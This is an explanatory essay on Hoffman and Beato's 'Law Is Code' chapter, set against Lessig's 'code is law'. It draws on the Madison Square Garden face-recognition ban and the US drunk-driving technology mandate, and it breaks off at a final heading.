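# Reid Hoffman's "Law Is Code" argument: technology as a regulatory tool

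## Lessig's "code is law" and the book that borrows it

"Law Is Code" is the eighth of eleven chapters in *Superagency* (2025), a book by Reid Hoffman and Greg Beato about what artificial intelligence could do for ordinary people. Hoffman co-founded the professional network LinkedIn and invests in AI companies; Beato writes about technology and culture. Their chapter is about rules with built-in enforcement. A driver can break an ordinary law against drunk driving and face the penalty afterwards. In an example from the chapter, which *AI Optimism, Agency and the Social Contract* (2026) discusses, a car could instead measure the driver's blood alcohol and lock. Hoffman and Beato ask what happens to a society when cars, buildings and programs start to work this way.

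The title reverses "code is law", a phrase the American law professor Lawrence Lessig made famous with *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999). The second edition, *Code version 2.0* (2006), makes the same argument with newer examples.

### Four constraints on one person

In the mid-1990s, many internet enthusiasts assumed that governments could not control it. John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told governments that they had "no sovereignty where we gather". Lessig disagreed. He argued that the early network was hard to police because its designers had given it no good way to identify users, and that other designers could change this. He expected merchants and governments to push for the change, and wrote that, "left to itself, cyberspace will become a perfect tool of control."

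Lessig explains this with a broader notion of regulation than lawyers usually use. He starts with a single person, whom he draws as a "pathetic dot", and identifies four constraints on what that person does. Law works through the threat of punishment, social norms through the threat of disapproval, and the market through price. The fourth constraint is architecture, his word for limits in the built world, such as a staircase that stops a wheelchair or a speed bump that slows a car. He uses smoking as his example, and the same four constraints exist online.

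| Constraint | On a smoker | On an internet user |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Shops may not sell cigarettes to minors; smoking on aircraft is illegal | Copyright and defamation law threaten penalties after the fact |
| Social norms | Passengers expect a smoker to ask before lighting up in a private car | Members of a knitting forum turn on someone who posts about party politics |
| Market | A higher price makes smoking harder to afford | Some sites charge for access |
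| Architecture | Nicotine makes quitting hard; a strong smell limits where a person can smoke | A login page shuts out anyone without a password |

The pressure on the smoker is the sum of all four, and a change in one can strengthen or weaken another. Lessig points out that America has no smoking police, and that smokers mostly feel their freedom limited by other people's expectations, more than by the law.

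Online, Lessig calls the fourth constraint code, meaning the "instructions embedded in the software or hardware" that make up the place. Code is the architecture of the internet. People can break a law or ignore a norm, but nobody can enter a building through a door that is not there, as the internet lawyer Mike Godwin put it in *A Book Review Of Code And Other Laws Of Cyberspace*, first published in 1999. Architecture constrains people whether or not they know about it, and no official has to judge the case.

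Lessig next argues that the people who write code choose what it allows. Programmers can let visitors remain anonymous or make them identify themselves, and they can allow encrypted messages or leave encryption out. Each choice protects some values and sacrifices others, and no setting is neutral, since code "is only ever made, and only ever made by us". De Filippi and Hassan (2018), in *Blockchain Technology as a Regulatory Technology*, object that Lessig's term "architecture" is too broad, because it covers both a river, which nobody designed, and a park bench shaped to keep people from sleeping on it. The objection is fair, but it doesn't weaken his argument about software, because someone always chooses how software works.

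### Regulating people by regulating things

If people write code, governments can tell them what to write. Lessig's account of how this works is the part of his theory closest to Hoffman and Beato's locking car, and he also uses cars to explain it. A government that wants more drivers to wear seatbelts can fine those who don't. It can pay for advertisements that make going without a belt shameful, or subsidise insurers who charge belted drivers less. It can also require manufacturers to fit automatic belts, or an ignition that won't work until the belt is fastened. The fine acts on the driver directly, while each of the other measures uses law to change one of the other three constraints, which then influences the driver.

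Lessig does not treat the built-in option as sinister in itself. His example is the theft of car radios. A legislature could threaten thieves with life in prison, which might well stop them but would be very expensive and barbarically disproportionate. Or manufacturers could program each radio to work in only one car, so that a stolen one is worthless. He thinks the second option is plainly better because it is both cheaper and more decent. But he does not think the more efficient option is always the more decent one, and he wants lawmakers to weigh both efficiency and decency when they choose among the four.

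The same indirect route explains why Lessig thought the internet was much easier to govern than Barlow believed. A government can give orders to a few companies instead of pursuing millions of users. Godwin recounts that the United States Congress had already done this several times by 1999. In 1994 it made telephone companies build their networks so that police could tap them, and in 1996 it required television makers to include the V-chip, which lets parents block programmes.

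Such orders work better when they are harder to escape. Members of a small discussion board can leave if they dislike its software. Leaving a large online service is harder, and avoiding a feature that the law requires in every digital device sold in the country is harder still. Some people fight code with code, as the writers of file-sharing programs did when they undermined copyright. Lessig accepts all this but argues that a constraint, like a statute, can regulate most people even if a skilled minority escapes it.

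### A warning about power that is hard to see

Lessig meant "code is law" as a warning, though out of context it can sound like a proposal to let software replace legislators. In a magazine essay, *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* (2000), he presented code as the latest in a series of threats to liberty. The American founders feared a strong federal government, John Stuart Mill feared the pressure of social convention, and twentieth-century progressives feared the injustices of the market. He argued that the regulator to fear in the age of the internet was code, and that people who equated liberty with freedom from government were overlooking it.

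Part of the danger is that nobody votes on code. Private firms write most of it, and the American Bill of Rights restrains the state, so a company can build a system that erodes privacy or free speech without raising what would normally count as a constitutional question. Godwin adds that the public has fewer ways to amend code than law. *About this Issue* (2009), a retrospective on the book from the libertarian forum Cato Unbound, summarizes it as a warning that corporate and other special interests could capture life online.

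Lessig prints a good objection to all this, a letter from the president of an internet business. The man wrote that software companies do not carry guns and badges, so he would take their rules over the government's any time. Lessig replies that his critic has conceded the main point, that companies do regulate people, and has merely picked a favourite regulator. Lessig is right about that, but the two regulators do differ, because a company cannot jail anyone and its customers can usually leave. The objection is strong where customers can easily leave. It loses most of its force where a government has ordered every manufacturer to install the same constraint, since customers then have no alternative and the state's power to punish indirectly backs the constraint.

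The other part of the danger is concealment. Lessig's most telling example is housing segregation. In 1948 the Supreme Court stopped courts from enforcing racial covenants, clauses in property deeds that barred sale to people of a particular race. By one estimate, such clauses had covered a quarter of the properties in south Chicago. Local governments then got much the same result by building highways without easy crossings between neighbourhoods, using railway tracks as dividers, and drawing zoning rules to match. The covenants' purpose had been explicit, but the roads looked like ordinary planning, and the segregation that followed looked like the residents' own choice.

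Lessig accepts speed bumps, which also control people through the shape of a street, because every driver knows why they are there. He objects when a government hides its purpose, writing that "the state has no right to hide its agenda."

It is easy to hide things in software. Lessig had already used his slogan in an April 1999 column, *The Code Is the Law*, preserved by Tech Insider, which compared two events. In 1995 the makers of the Netscape browser introduced cookies, small files that make it easier to track people across the web, and hardly anyone noticed. When Intel announced a processor with a built-in identification number in early 1999, users were furious. Lessig called that progress, because people had begun to watch the code as well as the legislature. For the same reason, he favoured open code, which anyone may inspect and modify, as a check on what governments could slip into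 software.

Other lawyers told Lessig that a statute expresses values a society has deliberately adopted, while software may express nobody's considered view. He did not deny this, but said that "we learn something useful from ignoring" such differences "for a bit". "Code is law" is a working comparison, which holds that code constrains people as law does and that they should therefore hold its authors to account as they do lawmakers. It does not imply that code has the authority of law or would be a good replacement for it.

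### What happens when the phrase is turned round

Lessig credits the idea to the legal scholar Joel Reidenberg, whose article "Lex Informatica" had argued that technical rules form a kind of law of their own. Cohen (2023), writing in Reidenberg's memory, treats that article and Lessig's book as the two founding texts of the field and finds Reidenberg's the subtler. Her description of the article, as a study of how governments might reassert themselves within systems that engineers had defined first, is already close to the reversed phrase, "law is code."

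"Code is law" describes how a program governs people even though no legislature passed it. When the phrase is reversed to "law is code", the question is whether a program can carry out an existing legal rule. This version has the advantage that elected lawmakers may support the rule, but problems arise in translating it into code.

An early example of the reversal appears in *Codelaw (an essay for "Rebooting America")* (2008), in which a lawyer and technologist who had worked at the Massachusetts Law Reform Institute described Beacon, the computer system the state used to distribute food stamps and other benefits. Programming errors sometimes cut people off from aid they were due. Faulty software in Colorado produced hundreds of thousands of wrong benefit calculations, and in New York advocates sued in federal court and won sweeping changes. The essayist reasoned that if citizens meet the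 law in practice through software, then Lessig's observation has a corollary, "law is code", and a democracy ought to treat that software as law.

The essayist worried more about programs that were "not necessarily right" than about bugs, which everyone agreed in principle someone should fix. Traditionally, an agency fills some of the gaps in a benefits statute with published rules, after hearing from the public, and a caseworker settles the rest. When software replaces the caseworker, a programmer has to pick one reading of every ambiguous clause, and that reading binds everyone. The programmer has in effect made law, often without knowing the subject and without answering to any voter. The essayist proposed opening the software to inspection and letting outsiders test it on difficult cases before release, much as agencies already invite comments on draft rules.

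De Filippi and Hassan, whose paper first appeared in 2016, use "law is code" more ambitiously, to describe a shift from code that has the effect of law to law that is drafted as code. They were prompted by the smart contract, a small program that runs automatically on a blockchain, which is a ledger that many computers keep jointly. They note that courts and police enforce an ordinary law after someone has broken it, whereas a technical rule acts beforehand by making the breach difficult to commit. They also see a drawback, since copy-protection software for music or films seldom recognises the exceptions that copyright law allows, such as parody or teaching.

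The reversed phrase was in circulation well before Hoffman and Beato used it, and it had several meanings. A distinction from the legal scholar Roger Brownsword, which Ződi and Bódig (2025) take up in *Is code destined to supersede law*, helps to separate them. Technology can assist the humans who apply a rule. It can apply the rule in their place, as Beacon did. Or it can make the forbidden act impossible, as when a car will not start for a drunk driver, which Brownsword calls technological management. A wrong decision by a benefits program can be appealed like any other, but a locked car strands its driver at the time, whatever a court might later decide.

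### The book and its author's interests

*Superagency* is an optimistic book about AI, concerned mainly with human agency, which Hoffman defines as people's ability to make choices and exert influence on their own lives. In the introduction, reprinted as *The Techno-Humanist Compass*, he argues that earlier inventions from the printing press to the car seemed dehumanising at first but mostly enlarged that ability. He expects the same of AI if billions of people get hands-on access to it and developers correct their products as they learn from use. He calls the collective result superagency, which he defines on his website as the "widespread empowerment" that comes when millions of people get a breakthrough technology at the same time, so that each gains from everyone else's new powers as well as from their own. He has a financial interest in this outcome and lists his stakes in the introduction.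 He joined Microsoft's board in 2017, was an early donor to OpenAI, led the first investment in its for-profit arm in 2019 and sat on its board until early 2023. He also co-founded the chatbot company Inflection AI and invests in other AI companies through the venture firm Greylock.

Some of that has since changed. In June 2026, the interviewer in Masters of Scale's *Reid Hoffman says the AI race is not a cage match* introduced him as an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, which had each filed to go public. Hoffman said in the interview that he would not stand again for Microsoft's board because he wanted to concentrate on Manas AI, a drug-discovery company he co-founded. *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board* (Bishop, 2026) dates his departure to December 2026.

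Hoffman anticipates the charge that his optimism is salesmanship. He replies that he invests in AI because he thinks it can do great good, and that he watches for its dangers because he wants it to succeed. There is no particular reason to doubt his sincerity. The Kirkus Reviews reviewer nonetheless calls the ideas in *Superagency* "industry-friendly", and Lessig's questions about who writes the code and who can check it are just as pressing when the people writing it mean well.

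## What the chapter argues: its hopes and its cautions

While most of *Superagency* is about AI that people use, "Law Is Code" is about technology that stops people from doing things. It directly follows "Informational GPS", a chapter that compares AI to satellite navigation because it guides people through complicated questions without forcing a direction on them. Drivers can always ignore a navigation system, but they can't ignore the alcohol sensor in the car that Hoffman and Beato describe on page 170.

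### The case for the locked car

Drunk drivers kill people, and the threat of punishment stops only some of them. A car that will not move for a drunk driver prevents the crash and spares the driver an arrest and a criminal record. Lessig saw the same attraction in a car radio that is worthless to a thief.

The example also fits the outlook of the whole book. Hoffman and Beato set out four principles for AI, and two of them apply to the car. They hold that innovation and safety support each other, and that sharing data can empower people instead of controlling them, provided designers build the system to serve human agency. In the introduction, they argue that people avoid bad futures most reliably when they "steer toward a better one", and a future in which cars prevent drunk-driving deaths is a fair example.

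Hoffman and Beato know that many readers will think of Orwell. KQED's *In "SuperAgency," Reid Hoffman Argues AI Will Empower, not Diminish, Us* describes them as countering the fear of "Orwellian compliance" with the history of the car, which made ordinary people more mobile. Beato told the podcast Keen On America that there would be nothing Orwellian about the AI revolution, and pointed to Pol.is and Remesh, two platforms that gather and sort the opinions of large groups. He was discussing the book in general, but such tools could also let many more people help write the built-in rules they would live under.

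The principle about data comes with a condition, and whether a car's alcohol sensor meets it depends on where the readings go. A reading that never leaves the car protects the driver and everyone nearby. If the manufacturer passes it to an insurer or an employer, the sensor becomes a means of surveillance. Hoffman accepts in the book that trust is the basic difficulty, since many people doubt that companies and governments will do the right thing with their data.

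Drunk driving is also close to the easiest example to choose, because almost nobody defends it. *AI Optimism, Agency and the Social Contract*, a March 2026 blog post about the book, asks whether the locked car is utopian or dystopian, and then what we would say if the rule were about seat belts or speed limits. Plenty of careful people occasionally speed, and many who would welcome the alcohol lock would resent a car that refused to go above 70. The mechanism is the same in both, so the appeal of the locked car may come mostly from how bad drunk driving is. The example is weak evidence that other laws should be built into machines.

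### The argument from voluntary compliance

Hoffman and Beato present the car as a possibility, but on page 174 they make a claim about how law works now. In the passage that *AI Optimism, Agency and the Social Contract* quotes, they write that almost all laws are "largely dependent on your voluntary decision to comply with them". Police matter, but they are "just part of a much larger social fabric" of cooperation, trust and shared norms. Hoffman and Beato connect this to the social contract, the idea that political authority rests on an agreement among the people it governs. They say that voluntary compliance "rather than constant enforcement" keeps the contract working.

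With the car added, the argument runs like this:

1. Almost every law depends mainly on people choosing to obey it.
2. Policing is one part of a wider fabric of trust and norms, and the social contract needs that voluntary obedience in order to function.
3. Cheap sensors and AI make constant enforcement possible.
4. So the technology could change the social contract itself, as well as how effectively any single law works.

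Hoffman and Beato assert the claims about obedience and the social fabric outright. They illustrate the claim about sensors with examples, and these claims lead to the conclusion.

Page 174 is about why people obey laws. PrometheusRoot, a site that summarises books about AI, instead describes the chapter as a case for "software-style regulation", with laws that legislators can update as technology changes. That may be a fair account of how Hoffman wants governments to regulate AI, but how often legislators update laws is a separate question from why people obey them.

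The claim that most obedience is voluntary has good support. Rasmusen (2015), in *Law, Coercion, and Expression*, reviews two books on why people obey the law. He writes that nobody believes penalties motivate all compliance, and he doubts that they are the typical motive. Research in psychology also suggests that people who choose to comply do so for longer and carry the habit into other parts of their lives.

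People comply "voluntarily" for different reasons, though. Most people would refrain from murder even if no law forbade it, whereas someone who waits at a red light on an empty road at three in the morning does so because it is the law. An alcohol lock restricts a person who would never drive drunk very little, but it matters to people who are tempted to, including those who would have resisted.

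Some laws also depend very little on voluntary compliance. Most employees never decide whether to pay income tax on their wages, because their employer withholds it before paying them. Withholding is decades old, and the social contract has survived it. Hoffman and Beato say "almost all" laws, so this example doesn't refute them, but it does suggest that a society can automate a few rules without much damage. Their worry makes more sense if it is about automating a great many rules at once.

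Hoffman and Beato use "social contract" in a more everyday sense than philosophers usually do, to mean the decision to obey that each person makes again and again. Philosophers mostly use the phrase when they ask what gives a government its authority. Chung and Schiff, in *AI and the Social Contract*, compare the governance of AI with five versions of social contract theory, from Hobbes to Nozick. They distinguish explicit consent from tacit consent and from hypothetical consent, the agreement that people would give under suitable conditions.

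The public can consent to a rule that individuals have no choice but to obey. If voters backed alcohol locks in cars by a huge majority, the locks would have as much consent behind them as any law gets, even though no driver could choose whether to comply. Hobbes, who thought agreements worthless without a power to enforce them, would presumably have approved of the locks.

If the public has agreed to the locks, any loss has to lie in the social fabric. At a farm stall with an honesty box, for example, each customer who pays gives the farmer a reason to go on trusting customers. A vending machine would end the theft, but the farmer would no longer learn whether the neighbours can be trusted. If trust is like this in general, and people keep it up by relying on one another, then constant enforcement could weaken it even while every law works perfectly. That claim about how societies behave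 needs evidence. Without it, the argument shows that the social contract might change but leaves open whether the change would be for the worse.

### Madison Square Garden

As a caution, Hoffman and Beato cite a real case involving Madison Square Garden, the Manhattan arena where the New York Knicks play. Its owner, MSG Entertainment, whose chief executive is James Dolan, also operates Radio City Music Hall and the Beacon Theatre. In June 2022, the company adopted a policy of excluding lawyers whose firms were suing it until the litigation ended (Malone, 2025, *Exclusionary Tech at Sports and Entertainment Venues*). The ban covered every lawyer at the firm, including those not working on the case.

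The company enforced it with face recognition. The software could identify hundreds of lawyers from photographs on their firms' websites. When one of them came to a venue, an algorithm suggested a match, and security staff turned the person away, even if they had a ticket.

According to the New York State Bar Association (2023), whose working group studied the ban, the company's stated concern was that opposing lawyers might talk to its employees, which professional ethics rules prohibit, and might pick up information outside the proper court process. This concern makes some sense for a lawyer who is working on the case, but very little for a colleague at the same firm who has never seen the file.

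In November 2022 the best-known target, a mother, accompanied her daughter on a Girl Scouts trip to see the Rockettes, the dance troupe at Radio City. The system identified her and guards removed her, although she had no part in her firm's lawsuit, according to the complaint that *Madison Square Garden Owner Facing Class Action* describes. The complaint also says guards ejected a 61-year-old civil rights and personal injury lawyer from the Garden in January 2023, again because of his firm's litigation.

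When the Rockettes story caused an outcry, the company pointed out that it had warned the woman's firm. According to the New York State Bar Association, the company notified the firm on October 28 and November 14, 2022, that all its lawyers were unwelcome while it was suing one of the company's restaurants.

The notices connect the case to the argument on page 174. Much like an ordinary law, such a letter tells people the rule and relies on them to keep it. The company could have made the same rule twenty years earlier, but without face recognition it would have been almost unenforceable. A lawyer who ignored the letter could have walked in with thousands of other people, and no guard could have memorised hundreds of faces. Unlike the locked car, though, the system needed a guard to act on the software's suggestion, and the guard could in principle have let the woman stay.

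### What the courts and regulators did

Lawyers fought the ban with limited success. *Madison Square Garden's use of facial recognition technology to bar certain lawyers* (Free Speech Project, 2023) records that a state judge said the ban violated New York's civil rights law. The state attorney general also opened an inquiry, but neither action stopped the company from scanning visitors' faces.

The State Liquor Authority charged that the ban on lawyers broke a rule requiring venues with a New York liquor licence to admit the public. Dolan sued the authority, called it a "gangster-like governmental organization", and held up a flyer on television with the phone number and email address of the official who ran it. He lost the suit, but Kost (2026) reports in *State drops case over MSG lawyer blacklist, issues $30K fine for paperwork* that the authority dropped its charges over the ban in a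 July 2026 settlement. The three venues paid $10,000 each on a separate charge of making an unauthorised corporate change.

Reporting in 2026 suggested that the company's surveillance extended beyond its dispute with some law firms. Hackers had published material from its files, according to Jezebel's *Madison Square Garden Not Beating "Surveillance State" Accusations by Keeping Dossiers* (2026). *Madison Square Garden Made Dossier on Activists Who Opposed Facial Recognition* (Cox, 2026) described one document, titled "Facial Recognition Activists.docx", that collected critics' comments and tweets about the face recognition programme. Keeping a file on critics is very different from banning them, but it is hard to see how it relates to the company's stated reason for its policy, which was lawyers questioning staff.

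*MSG Data Breach Lawsuit Could Test Liability for Sports Venues* (Romano, 2026) reports that a former visitor, Carlos Avalos, filed a class action over the breach on June 16, 2026, accusing the company of negligence. A venue that collects data to control its visitors also has to keep that data safe, and visitors bear part of the harm when it fails.

In another allegation, which remains disputed, *Wired* reported that the company tracked celebrities who came to the Garden and categorised them by race, sexuality and gender, according to Paste's *MSG is suing Wired over recent surveillance article*. The company sued for defamation, and *Wired* called the company's accusations "baseless and ridiculous", according to Law360's *MSG Claims Wired Lied In Article About Celebrity 'Risk' List*.

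By August 2026, city politicians had gone further than the courts. A city bill would ban businesses that are open to the public from scanning customers' faces. Its sponsors said that Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration and a majority of the City Council supported it (Lane, 2026, *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'*). The bill would affect many businesses besides the Garden, since many of the city's shops also use the technology.

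### A private list and a public law

The Garden's ban and the locked car both use a machine to enforce a rule, but the rules differ. A drink-driving law applies to everyone, a legislature passes it in public, and each driver can comply by staying sober. The Garden's rule applied to people because of who employed them. The Girl Scout's mother could have complied only by staying away, changing jobs or persuading her firm to drop a client. The company was also a party to the disputes that triggered the ban, so it was using the ban to pressure people who had taken it to court.

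Private watch lists come with few safeguards. The New York State Bar Association's *Privacy vs. Security* points out that no set guideline determines who goes on one, even when the purpose is as reasonable as keeping stalkers away from Taylor Swift. In a New York State Senate statement, Senator Kristen Gonzalez asked, if the Garden could ban an attorney, "what recourse is there for the average New Yorker?" It was a good question, because the people on the Garden's list were lawyers, who are unusually well equipped to sue, and even they had limited success.

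The company's defenders can reply, with some justification, that owners have always decided whom to admit and that nobody needs to see the Rockettes. Missing a concert is a small loss compared with losing the use of a car, and a customer who dislikes one venue can often go to another. But the Knicks play their home games at only one venue, and customers rarely stay away from a venue because it scans faces. According to the bar association's article, Swift's use of the technology did not reduce her audiences on a tour that earned more than a billion dollars. If many venues and shops adopt such systems, going elsewhere will no longer be much of a remedy.

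The Garden example is a strong reason to worry about easy enforcement by private companies. It is a much weaker objection to a public rule like the alcohol lock, because an elected legislature could require the lock, publish the standard and give drivers a way to challenge a faulty reading. Anyone who still objected to the car with those safeguards would have to rely on the argument from voluntary compliance.

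### How much of Lessig's warning survives

Hoffman and Beato adopt Lessig's idea that code is a sort of law. They also keep much of his warning about private power in their discussion of the Garden case, where the ban on lawyers is a very clear example of that power.

Hoffman and Beato are more cautious than Lessig was about losing voluntary compliance. Lessig objected mainly to built-in rules that were hidden or unaccountable, and he accepted others, such as speed bumps. Hoffman and Beato's argument applies even to a rule that is public, popular and well designed, because people who cannot break a rule are not choosing to keep it.

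"Law Is Code" is more hopeful than some other responses to Lessig about what can hold such power in check. Boulos (2025), head of policy at the AI company Imbue, thinks Lessig was half right. He argues that code has become the threat to liberty that Lessig feared, but that markets have made the threat worse and norms have done little to restrain it, which leaves law as the last resort. This is awkward for the chapter, which relies heavily on "widely held norms of behavior". The Garden's conduct supports Boulos, since the company kept enforcing the ban despite intense public anger in late 2022. The city bill is an attempt to restrain such conduct by law after public disapproval failed to.

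### Whether agency requires the chance to disobey

The blogger's main objection is that the technology reduces freedom. *AI Optimism, Agency and the Social Contract* argues that laws express a consensus about how to live together, and that human agency consists in obeying many of them and falling short on others: "we have agency if we have choice." A driver in a locked car has no choice about driving drunk, so on this view the car reduces agency however many lives it saves. The charge is serious because the book measures technology by its effect on agency.

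Hoffman and Beato already grant much of it. They write on page 174 that law works through voluntary decisions, and they would hardly have stressed this if they thought it didn't matter when machines take the decision away. But they value voluntary compliance because the social contract depends on it, while the blogger values the choice as part of being free.

Suppose that societies with alcohol locks turned out to be as trusting and cooperative as before, with fewer deaths. That would resolve Hoffman and Beato's worry about the rule, but not the blogger's. The blogger would still have to explain why the freedom to drive drunk is worth keeping. A drunk driver can kill someone, ending that person's agency in Hoffman's sense of the word. The lock removes one of the driver's options and protects nearly all the options of everyone else on the road.

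The blogger also doubts that AI strengthens or weakens the social contract by itself, and expects it to amplify whatever institutions already exist. The Garden fits this view well, because Dolan's company already had grievances and the power to turn people away at the door. Face recognition let it use that power against hundreds of people at once.

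## Should machines make laws impossible to break?

Hardly anyone defends drunk driving, so people who dislike cars that lock out drunk drivers must be objecting to how the law is enforced. Legal scholars were debating this kind of enforcement years before *Superagency*, mostly in relation to other laws.

### Preventing an offence instead of punishing it

Legislatures usually deal with misconduct by forbidding it and attaching a penalty. Cheng (2006), in *Structural Laws and the Puzzle of Regulating Behavior*, calls this "fiat". He argues that it works badly against things that otherwise law-abiding people do all the time, such as speeding. Catching most speeders would take so many officers that the roads would feel like a police state. Heavy sentences for speeding would outrage the public, and research he cites suggests that people respond far more to the likelihood of getting caught than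 to the severity of the punishment.

Cheng thinks sporadic enforcement of laws does further damage. If nearly every driver speeds, police can stop whomever they like, which invites discrimination, and drivers come to treat the law as a game of chance.

His alternative is "structure", a mechanism that makes an offence less profitable or more troublesome. His main example of its success is tax withholding. Studies by the American tax authority consistently find much higher compliance for wages, interest and dividends, which are subject to withholding or automatic reporting, than for income subject to neither.

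An alcohol lock is a strong form of structure. It acts before anyone gets hurt, applies the same limit to every driver, and removes the roadside stop, where an officer's prejudice can matter. But a rule for new cars would exempt everyone with an old one, including people who keep theirs so they can drive drunk. Morse (2019), in *GOVERNMENT-TO-ROBOT ENFORCEMENT*, sees a similar gap in software that applies the law for its users, since people who don't use it may be disproportionately rich or disproportionately likely to break the law.

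Cheng thinks structure should keep most people from breaking the law and that punishment should remain for the determined few. He does not recommend laws that nobody can break. In *(Im)Perfect Enforcement*, Calo poses a harder question, which he credits to the law professor Jonathan Zittrain: if we had "the power to switch off murder", would we decline to use it? Declining would mean letting people die so that murderers could still choose to kill. Calo also asks what harm there is in bolting rubbish bins to the pavement, as New York once did to stop thefts.

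Anyone who would make murder impossible accepts that an unbreakable law can be good. Any objection they have must then be about which laws are made unbreakable, who controls the technology that enforces them, or how living under a great many of them affects people.

### When the law itself is wrong

Calo's essay also offers a good counterexample. By 1931 an official commission had found that the American government could not make everyone obey Prohibition, despite enormous effort. A few years later, a doctor at a chemical plant learned that alcohol was making some of the workers ill and that most of them had stopped drinking. The cause was disulfiram, a chemical used in making rubber, which doctors now prescribe for alcoholism. Because disulfiram dissolves in water, Calo wonders whether federal agents would have put it in Chicago's water supply if its effect had been discovered earlier. He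 thinks they would not have, because regulating people that way would not have occurred to them.

If machines had made Prohibition impossible to break, the mass disobedience that showed the law was failing would have disappeared, and with it much of the pressure for repeal. In Calo's summary, Zittrain's *The Future of the Internet* (2008) warns that perfect enforcement can make bad rules hard to undo, discourage creative work and shift power from citizens to the state. Zittrain worries especially about "tethered appliances", devices that stay connected to their makers after the sale, because a court could order the maker to delete a feature from all of them at once. A government has less reason to keep its rules tolerable if it needs the cooperation of only a dozen manufacturers rather than millions of people.

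Defenders can rightly reply that a legislature can repeal a built-in rule like any other, and that software makes the change quick. But the people hurt most by an unjust law are often those with the least say in repealing it. Calo points out that if the law had been built into the bus, Rosa Parks would never have reached the front. Henry David Thoreau could not have refused to pay a tax in protest if it had been automatically deducted from his pay.

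The loss of civil disobedience is a weak objection to cars that lock out drunk drivers, because nobody drives drunk as a protest and anyone who thinks the alcohol limit is too strict can campaign against it without breaking it. The objection is strong, however, when machines automatically enforce laws on assembly, speech or copying.

Calo adds that when an offence becomes impossible, there are no cases for prosecutors to bring or judges to review. Opponents can still challenge the rule as a whole, but courts no longer hear awkward individual cases. Suppose a man who has been drinking needs to drive his bleeding wife to hospital because no ambulance will come. If he drove, a prosecutor might drop the charge, or a jury might acquit him. A car with an alcohol sensor would prevent him from driving despite the emergency.

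### Personal instructions and perfect obedience

A law can be automated without making it impossible to break. *AI and Microdirectives*, a 2023 essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Jon Penney, describes a future in which AI systems interpret the law and send each person instructions on how to obey it. The legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett call these instructions microdirectives. One of their examples is a speed limit of 51.2 miles per hour for a driver with twelve years' experience on a rainy Tuesday afternoon. People could still disobey a microdirective, but the system would detect and record the violation, and prosecutors could use the record against them.

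Schneier and Penney object that nobody could read such a body of law, let alone check it, and that constant personal orders from an authority would frighten people out of lawful speech and action. They want legislators to require systems that people can understand, and to confine automated enforcement to areas where basic rights are not at stake. This criticism largely does not apply to the alcohol limit, because it is a single published number that is the same for nearly everyone.

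In *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, Günther (2026) argues that perfect obedience is a false ideal even when the law is clear. Citizens in a democracy both make the law and are bound by it, and they can hold one another responsible only because each understands the rules and could break them. If machines comply for them, people get less practice in moral judgement and eventually lose some of their ability to criticise the law. Günther borrows the phrase "moral atrophy" for this effect. He thinks personal directives would make it worse, because citizens who each live under a different rule cannot easily put themselves in one another's place and so have little basis for objecting together.

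The atrophy argument is partly a prediction about psychology, and the evidence for it is thin. Feldman (2025) gives it some support in *What Is Intrinsic Compliance Motivation?*, reporting that people who want to comply need less monitoring and often do more than the rule requires. But he doubts that inner motivation predicts behaviour reliably, and cites field experiments in which moral appeals to taxpayers did not significantly improve their reporting. None of this shows that people lose their conscience when a machine takes over one decision. Cheng expects nearly the opposite, that structural laws help social norms develop.

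Günther concedes that it would be hard to object publicly to a car that stops drunk drivers. He says the issue is one of degree, and that the danger comes when automation leaves no room for responsibility.

Some scholars predict the "death of law", with code replacing statutes and courts. Ződi and Bódig doubt this in *Is code destined to supersede law*. They agree that a rule guides people only if they can practically disobey it, so a lock controls behaviour without guiding it. But they point out that law also needs officials, disputes, higher rules that bind the lawmakers, and the cooperation of many ordinary people. They expect a shifting balance between law and code, with hard practical problems along the way.

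The example of the locked car supports them. Before any car can block its driver from starting it, Congress has to pass a statute, a federal agency has to write a standard, and carmakers have to certify that their cars meet it. The lock takes a duty away from drivers but gives carmakers a new one, which they can violate and which ordinary law still has to enforce.

### The alcohol-sensing car

Congress passed that statute in 2021 as Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act. Burke, in *US House rejects effort to defund mandate on anti-drunken driving tech*, traces it to Representative Debbie Dingell of Michigan, who took up the cause after a drunk driver killed a family from her state, the Abbases, in 2019. The section orders the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require technology against drunk driving in all new passenger cars. The technology must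 work without any special action by the driver and must "prevent or limit" the car's operation.

Since 2008 the government and the car industry have developed two sensors that measure alcohol directly. The breath sensor draws in air from near the driver and passes infrared light through it. Alcohol and carbon dioxide absorb different wavelengths, so the sensor can measure both, and the carbon dioxide reading shows how much the car's air has diluted the driver's breath. The touch sensor, which could sit in the start button, shines near-infrared light into a fingertip and estimates the alcohol in the tissue from the light that comes back. Another approach uses cameras and steering data to infer drunkenness from eye movements, facial features and swerving.

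The statute allows either approach, but they enforce different rules. A breath or touch sensor applies the existing legal limit of 0.08 grams of alcohol per decilitre of blood. A camera system covers any driver who "may be impaired", which could include a tired or ill driver who has drunk nothing. Engineers would then decide how much impairment is too much, as programmers decide what ambiguous clauses in a benefits statute mean. Schneier and Penney's criticism of opaque systems fits the camera far better than the breath sensor.

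NHTSA had until November 15, 2024, to issue a final rule. Its only formal step has been *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), an advance notice in which it asked the public for information and set aside drugged driving because the technology was too immature. The notice drew more than 3,000 comments. In *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a February report to Congress, NHTSA said it remained committed to a rule but knew of no product on sale that detects alcohol impairment both accurately and passively. It had still not formally proposed a rule by October 24, 2026, according to Fix's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026), a column hostile to the mandate.

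Mothers Against Drunk Driving, the main group campaigning for the rule, says the technology already exists. MADD's *HALT Drunk Driving Law* (2026) cites a breath-sensor design, estimated to cost $150 to $200 per car, that carmakers received in 2025, and a camera system due in two Japanese models in 2028. The group is right about the designs, but turning them into products that meet the statute will take more work.

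The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimates that the technology would save more than 10,000 lives a year. Crashes involving a driver over the legal alcohol limit killed 12,429 people in the United States in 2023, according to NHTSA, and 11,904 in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Links Impaired-Driving Enforcement to Laken Riley Act* (2026). Saving 10,000 lives would mean preventing about five-sixths of the 2024 deaths, which would require nearly every car to have a system that nearly always works. Old cars stay on the road for a long time, so the savings would build up slowly.

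### How often the car would be wrong

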